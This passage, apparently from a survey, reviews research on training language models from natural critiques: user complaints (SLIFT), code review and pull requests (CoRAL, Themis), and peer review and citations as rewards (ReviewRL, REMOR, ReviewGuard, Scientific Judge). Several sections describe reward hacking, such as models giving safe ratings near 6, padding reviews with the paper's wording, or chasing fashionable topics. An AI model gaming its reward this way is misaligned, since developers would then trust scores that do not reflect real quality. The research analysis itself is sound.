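On real conversations, Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the points Fix, 42.9% Spec and 37.7% Null. By this test, only the Fix points should change how the model answers everyone.

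SLIFT trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from the Fix points with a version of the log-ratio method, plus a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The second learns from the Spec points. It reads the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a change, which the first add-on carries out. This stage no longer requires the user's original complaint.

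After training on real conversations, a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model gained 3.8 points on IFEval and 2.5 on AlpacaEval, while its MMLU-Pro score hardly changed. Training the default behaviour on both Fix and Spec points lowered the IFEval and AlpacaEval scores by about two points each. The IFEval score fell more, from 69.7 to 57.6, when the second add-on was trained without examples of answers to leave alone, probably because it kept adding refinements that broke instructions the answer had already followed.

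Li and colleagues also compared SLIFT with training on preference pairs. On a benchmark with simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9, while training on the pairs lowered it to 47.8. But a model made the pairs by rewriting answers in response to the same feedback, so this result doesn't show how complaints compare with people's own choices between answers.

Simulated users also give more helpful feedback than real users. A language model judged 97.0% of their feedback on that benchmark to be relevant, specific and actionable, compared with 50.4% of real users' feedback. Results with simulated users, including the rapid personalisation of Qwen3-4B, may therefore overstate what a model could learn from ordinary complaints.

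SLIFT's second add-on has no information about who is asking. It can learn that people who ask for an explanation of a difficult idea often want an everyday analogy, but a request for a pasta recipe doesn't show that the user is vegan. For the model to apply that preference next time without imposing it on everyone else, a developer would need to store it for that user or train a separate add-on for them.

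## What code review and peer review have taught models

Most users who complain to a chatbot write only a line or two, and few are experts in what they asked about. Code reviewers and referees usually know their subject and write at greater length. Public archives also keep the code or paper under review, and often show what happened to it next.

Researchers have used these archives to train models to imitate reviewers' comments, to judge work by predicting reviewers' scores or decisions, and to improve the work itself by writing better code or papers. To get a reward for the work, a developer needs a model that judges it or evidence that a comment improved it. Imitation alone isn't enough, because a model could write "Please add a test for this" under every program and sound much like a real reviewer, yet be unable to tell which of two programs is better.

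### Rewarding a comment for the fix it leads to

Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, trained a model called CoRAL to write review comments. They used naturally occurring critiques from 176,616 review rounds in public GitHub projects, covering nine programming languages. Each round contains the code a programmer submitted, a reviewer's comment and the revised code.

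The researchers first fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a language model for code, to imitate the reviewers' comments. This kind of training penalises a good comment for using different words. In one of their examples, a reviewer asks, "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?" A model that suggests initialising the variable before the loop makes the same point but gets little credit for it. They therefore continued with reinforcement learning and compared two kinds of reward:

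- **Similarity in meaning.** The reward is the cosine similarity that another model calculates between the generated comment and the reviewer's.
- **Usefulness for a fix.** A second CodeLlama model, trained to revise code, receives the original code and the generated comment. The reward depends on how closely its revision matches the one the programmer actually made.

The usefulness reward should discourage comments such as "The code is unnecessarily complex and not well-written", which don't identify what the second model should change. A comment that suggests a specific simplification is more likely to lead the second model to the fix the programmer made.

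The researchers evaluated CoRAL with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with the reviewer's comment on a scale from 0 to 100. The median was 7.1 after imitation alone and 7.7 with the similarity reward. With the usefulness reward, it was 8.7 when the reward measured the overlap between the two revisions, but only 7.3 when the reward used the second model's training loss. So rewarding a comment for its effect on the code could bring its wording closer to the reviewer's than rewarding similarity did. OpenAI's o3-mini rated the best version of CoRAL above the imitation model in 70% of comparisons and below it in 25%. Its ratings matched a human judge's on 76 of 100 pairs.

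Another problem with the usefulness reward is that it treats the programmer's revision as the right answer, so a comment that reports a serious bug would earn little if the programmer never fixed it. Bad comments can score well because most of the code probably stays the same between versions. The average overlap was already 0.77 before reinforcement learning and rose to 0.84. Testing the second model without any comment would show how much of that overlap is due to the comments.

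CoRAL's reward scores review comments rather than programs. Every round in its data includes a comment, so the data has no examples of code that a reviewer approved without one, and the reward can't be used to judge when a policy's code is good enough.

But the same data could train a reward model for code. The original and revised versions form a pair, the revised one is probably better, and the comment gives a reason. RM-NLHF needs this combination, which most naturally occurring critiques lack. The labels would be wrong wherever a programmer followed bad advice, so anyone training the model would want to run tests on both versions where possible.

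### Learning from merged changes

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing*, aimed to improve code rather than comments. They collected 16.4 million pull requests from GitHub and kept 3.05 million. About 38% of the originals changed no core source code, 25% seemed to involve bots, and 24.5% lacked a merge or approval, with some overlap. They then limited length and the number of pull requests per project, which left about two million for training.

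Each pull request became a single text containing its title and description, any linked bug report, the original code, the edits and finally the comments. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to predict these texts token by token, then trained on about 75,000 examples of locating and fixing faults. It solved 30.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from Python projects that tests each fix by running it. The model solved 17.6% without training on the pull requests, and 20.4% when they were replaced with a similar amount of GitHub data prepared by an older method.

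Reviewers' comments probably contributed little to this gain. They come at the end of each text, so they can't help the model predict the edits. Learning to predict the comments might still help it recognise faults, as in the feedback modelling described earlier. But the texts include only the code before the pull request and the final version. If a reviewer pointed out a fault in an early draft and the programmer fixed it, the comment appears after code that no longer has the fault. In the example Zhu and colleagues print, the only comment is a maintainer's approval.

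Including the linked bug reports raised the score of a version trained only on Python pull requests from 25.7% to 27.8%. Removing the comments in a similar test would show whether they help at all.

The maintainers' decisions had a clearer role because they determined which changes the model imitated. This reduces each review to a yes-or-no filter. It also discards rejected changes, along with the comments that may best explain what maintainers won't accept.

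### A reward model for code, and what tests miss

In *Themis*, Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš (2026) trained scalar reward models that score the code itself. A user can ask for a score on correctness, speed, memory use, readability, security or any combination of these. The models learned from more than 350,000 pairs of programs in eight languages.

Many of the pairs are versions of a file before and after a change on GitHub. Each change must belong to a merged pull request, because Paul and colleagues treat merging as implicit human approval. Search terms and classifiers pick out changes that seem to serve one of the five criteria. Several language models then check that each change has a single purpose, and a model writes a request that both versions could answer. Other pairs come from programming contests and from AI-written code with deliberately inserted bugs.

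Themis relies on maintainers' decisions, but the process Paul and colleagues describe doesn't use review comments. If a programmer rewrote a function because a reviewer found it confusing, Themis learns that the new version is more readable but isn't given the complaint.

On the team's own benchmark, the largest Themis model picked the better program in 91.8% of pairs, compared with 81.2% for the best existing reward model. Themis may have had an advantage, because some of the benchmark's pairs were produced by the same process as its training data, though from different projects and later dates.

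In a further experiment, an eight-billion-parameter version trained only on correctness pairs identified the more correct program 90.3% of the time, but the more readable one only 62.3% of the time and the faster one 58.8%. The version trained on all five criteria scored 91.8%, 86.1% and 83.7%, so learning the other criteria didn't make it worse at judging correctness.

Unit tests, like a model that assesses only correctness, can miss that a program is slow, insecure or unreadable. Paul and colleagues add that someone has to supply the tests, that AI-written tests are often brittle or wrong, and that the code must run by itself, whereas most real code depends on other files or libraries. Where good tests exist, they are still hard to beat as a reward, because they don't depend on a reviewer's taste or attention.

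Code reviewers comment mostly on what tests don't check, especially how easy the code is to maintain. A developer could use tests to reject programs that don't work and a reward model trained on review comments to rank the rest. Some comments, such as a report that the code crashes on an empty list, could become tests. No test can check a comment like "This function does too much", so a reward for following such advice has to rely on the judgement of the reviewer or other readers.

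### AI referees and their rewards

Papers have no equivalent of a test suite that checks the whole work. In CycleResearcher, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2024, a model called CycleReviewer instead learns from peer reviews to assess papers, and its assessments reward a second model that writes them. This uses peer review directly as a reward, but the reward is only as good as CycleReviewer's assessments.

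In *ReviewRL*, Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested an eight-billion-parameter CycleReviewer on 472 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Its ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.48 with the average human ratings, where 1 means the two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. The test was easier than real reviewing because the researchers chose papers spread evenly across the range of ratings, while many papers in their training data had ratings between 5 and 6 out of 10. A paper-writing policy trained against this model could exploit its many mistakes.

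Zeng and colleagues built a reviewer of their own, ReviewRL, from a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model. It searches for related work, then writes a review and gives a rating. After learning to imitate reviews, it trained with the reward

reward = ½ × rule-based reward + ½ × judge's verdict

The rule-based part combines a penalty for missing sections with a measure of agreement with human referees:

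agreement = exp(−(average human rating − model's rating)² / (2σ²))

Here σ controls how fast the reward falls as the ratings move apart. If σ is 1, a rating one point off earns 0.61 and a rating two points off earns 0.14. The judge's verdict is 1 if another language model prefers the new review to a reference review, and 0 if it prefers the reference. For many papers, the reference is a language model's summary of several human reviews. If nothing is missing and agreement has full weight, a review whose rating is one point off earns about 0.80 if the judge prefers it and 0.30 if not.

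Zeng and colleagues found that rewarding only agreement with human ratings led to generic reviews with little analysis or useful advice. The table shows the scores, from 1 to 5, that Llama 3.3 70B gave the reviews on three qualities.

| Reviewer | Correct claims | Analytical depth | Useful suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | 3.72 | 3.00 | 2.86 |
| ReviewRL, imitation only | 4.18 | 3.99 | 3.97 |
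| ReviewRL, rule-based reward only | 4.17 | 3.96 | 3.90 |
| ReviewRL, full reward | 4.52 | 4.18 | 4.12 |

The rating reward has the same weakness as outcome reward, since a review can earn the full reward without finding the paper's faults. The model can also learn to give safe ratings, as it did when Zeng and colleagues skipped the imitation stage and it rated almost everything around 6.

The correlation between ReviewRL's ratings and human ratings rose from 0.34 after imitation alone to 0.63 with the full reward. A developer could use those ratings to reward papers. The evidence about the reviews themselves is weaker, because language models judged them in both training and evaluation. ReviewRL may have learned to write reviews that other models rate as thorough.

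### Defining a good review by its parts

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, tried to specify what a good review contains. Their reward adds up nine measurements:

reward = w₁ × share of criticism + w₂ × share of suggestions + … + w₉ × overlap with the paper

The first eight measurements are the shares of a review's sentences that contain criticism, suggestions, examples, praise, remarks on importance, and comments on methods, results or presentation. The last is how much wording the review shares with the paper, a rough sign of relevance. The model, which also has seven billion parameters, first learned from the ICLR reviews that scored highest on these measurements.

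One version, REMOR-U, weights all nine measurements equally. The other, REMOR-H, uses the weights that best predicted people's votes between pairs of reviews. When the weights are scaled to add up to 9, overlap with the paper gets 8.67 and criticism gets 0.01, the minimum the researchers allowed. Overlap needs a fairly large weight because it seldom rises above 0.1, but it outweighs everything else even after accounting for that.

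Training on these weights gave poor results. REMOR-H's reviews were long and repetitive, and Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred those from REMOR-U. They suggest that the voters saw criticism as negative. But they had few votes, and people may like a review that stays close to the paper without wanting ever more of its wording. Once a policy maximised overlap with the paper's wording, high overlap no longer indicated a relevant review.

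Both versions of REMOR scored more than twice as high as human reviews, but on the rewards designed for training them, and nobody ran a blind comparison with human readers. The reward also doesn't depend on whether a criticism is true, so a review could score higher for complaining that a paper has no control group when it has one. Because the reward measures the contents of a review, it can't be used to judge whether a model has written a good paper.

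### Training on reviews, then on citations

A model that predicted referees perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, tried to correct some of these mistakes using citations. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16,861 machine-learning papers with their reviews, the authors' replies and the average ratings. They then applied reinforcement learning on 5,567 accepted papers, with the reward

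reward = 10 − 1.8 × |model's rating − target| + bonus, where target = min(10, citations / 5)

The model earns a 4-point bonus for rating a paper at least 7 if the paper has more than 150 citations. A paper with 30 citations has a target of 6, so a rating of 6 earns the full 10 points and a rating of 8 earns 6.4. A paper with 200 citations has a target of 10, so a rating of 9 earns 12.2 points, including the bonus, and a rating of 6 earns 2.8.

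The researchers kept 2,365 papers that conferences had rejected, but that later appeared elsewhere, out of both stages of training. The table shows the Spearman correlation between ratings and later citations for two groups of these papers and for accepted papers.

| Papers | Human referees | Model trained on reviews | Model also trained on citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,000 most cited of the 2,365 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
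| 218 of the 2,365, first public after June 2024 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Accepted papers | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.43 |

The last row is the weakest evidence for the citation reward, because the model trained on accepted papers and their citations. The first row is also selective, because the researchers chose its papers by their later citations. On all 2,365 papers, the final model's correlation was 0.61.

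In the first row, two-thirds of the improvement over human referees came from training on reviews, before the citation reward. A model that learns from thousands of reviews may average out the personal opinions that make any one set of referees unreliable. Qwen may also have learned some papers' later reputations from its original training text. The second row makes that less likely to be the full explanation, because its papers became public after the June 2024 cut-off for Qwen's training data.

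But much of what predicts citations has nothing to do with careful reviewing. Simple methods that use a paper's title, abstract, topic, year, venue and authors reached 0.53 on the 1,000 most cited papers, slightly better than the referees. The year helps because older papers have had more time to be cited. ReviewGuard reads only the beginning of each paper, up to about 2,000 tokens, so it can't be checking most papers' experiments. Removing the body text changed its correlation by less than 0.04.

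The corrections also affected few papers. Of the 2,365 rejected papers, 211 later had at least 29 citations. Referees had rated 1.4% of these 211 at 7 or higher, compared with 4.3% for the model trained only on reviews and 9.5% for ReviewGuard. A high citation count doesn't prove that the rejection was wrong, because the authors may have improved the paper before publishing it. Rasool and colleagues didn't systematically compare the rejected and published versions.

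The citation reward depends only on the rating, so it does not reward the model for writing a more accurate review. In a blind evaluation of 40 submissions, ReviewGuard's reviews scored 3.84 for factual accuracy, while those from the model trained only on reviews scored 3.92. The difference is too small to show that accuracy fell, but there was no sign that it improved.

### Learning from citations without reviews

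In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations instead of critiques. From 2.1 million papers, they built 720,341 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Both papers in a pair are from the same field and were published around the same time, so a model can't identify the more cited paper just by favouring older papers or more heavily cited fields. These are naturally occurring comparisons, like those other researchers have inferred from upvotes.

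The reward model Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers, then reasons about which will have more citations and picks one. Its training uses an outcome reward. In the tests, an answer counted only if the model picked the same paper when the order was swapped. The accuracy of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters rose from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. On 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data, its accuracy rose from 71.7% to 83.1%.

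Tong and colleagues then used Scientific Judge to train Scientific Thinker, which reads a paper's title and abstract and proposes follow-up research. For each paper, Scientific Thinker generates several ideas and Scientific Judge compares every pair. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. If there are four ideas and one beats two of the others, its reward is 2/3.

This method trains a policy to produce work, which most of the peer-review projects don't attempt. In Tong and colleagues' evaluation, Scientific Thinker's ideas beat those of the models it started from. But nobody has carried out these ideas, so there are no citations to confirm the result. Scientific Judge also learned from finished papers whose ideas had already worked, whereas a proposal with an attractive abstract can still fail in the first experiment.

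### What citations get wrong

Citations avoid some of the problems with referees' reviews, because they come from many more people and accumulate after others have had a chance to use the work. But they measure attention, which depends on much besides quality. Matching papers by field and date, as Tong and colleagues did, doesn't control for the authors' fame, the popularity of a narrow topic or the publicity a paper received. Like upvotes, citations can also attract more citations, because researchers find papers through other papers' references.

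In an example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge compares a new optimisation algorithm with a method for generating training data. It correctly predicts that the algorithm will be cited more, partly because algorithms stay relevant while methods for preparing data change quickly. The forecast would hold even if the algorithm's reported results were wrong. A policy trained on such forecasts could learn to choose broad, fashionable topics without learning to do sound research.

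Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that authors might rewrite titles and abstracts to raise their papers' predicted impact, and that a low prediction could reduce a paper's visibility and therefore its citations. They recommend ReviewGuard as an optional aid for editors and advise against using it to accept or reject papers.

Citations also arrive too late to help a policy with its latest work, whereas a referee can object as soon as a draft exists. A citation count, like a preference comparison, doesn't include reasons. A paper could have few citations because of a serious error, a dull subject or an unknown author.

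When a model learns from citation counts, criticism can even count in a paper's favor. If three later papers report that they couldn't reproduce a result, the original paper gains three citations. The sentences that explain what went wrong are naturally occurring critiques by people who tried to use the work, but ReviewGuard and Scientific Judge learn only from the citation totals.
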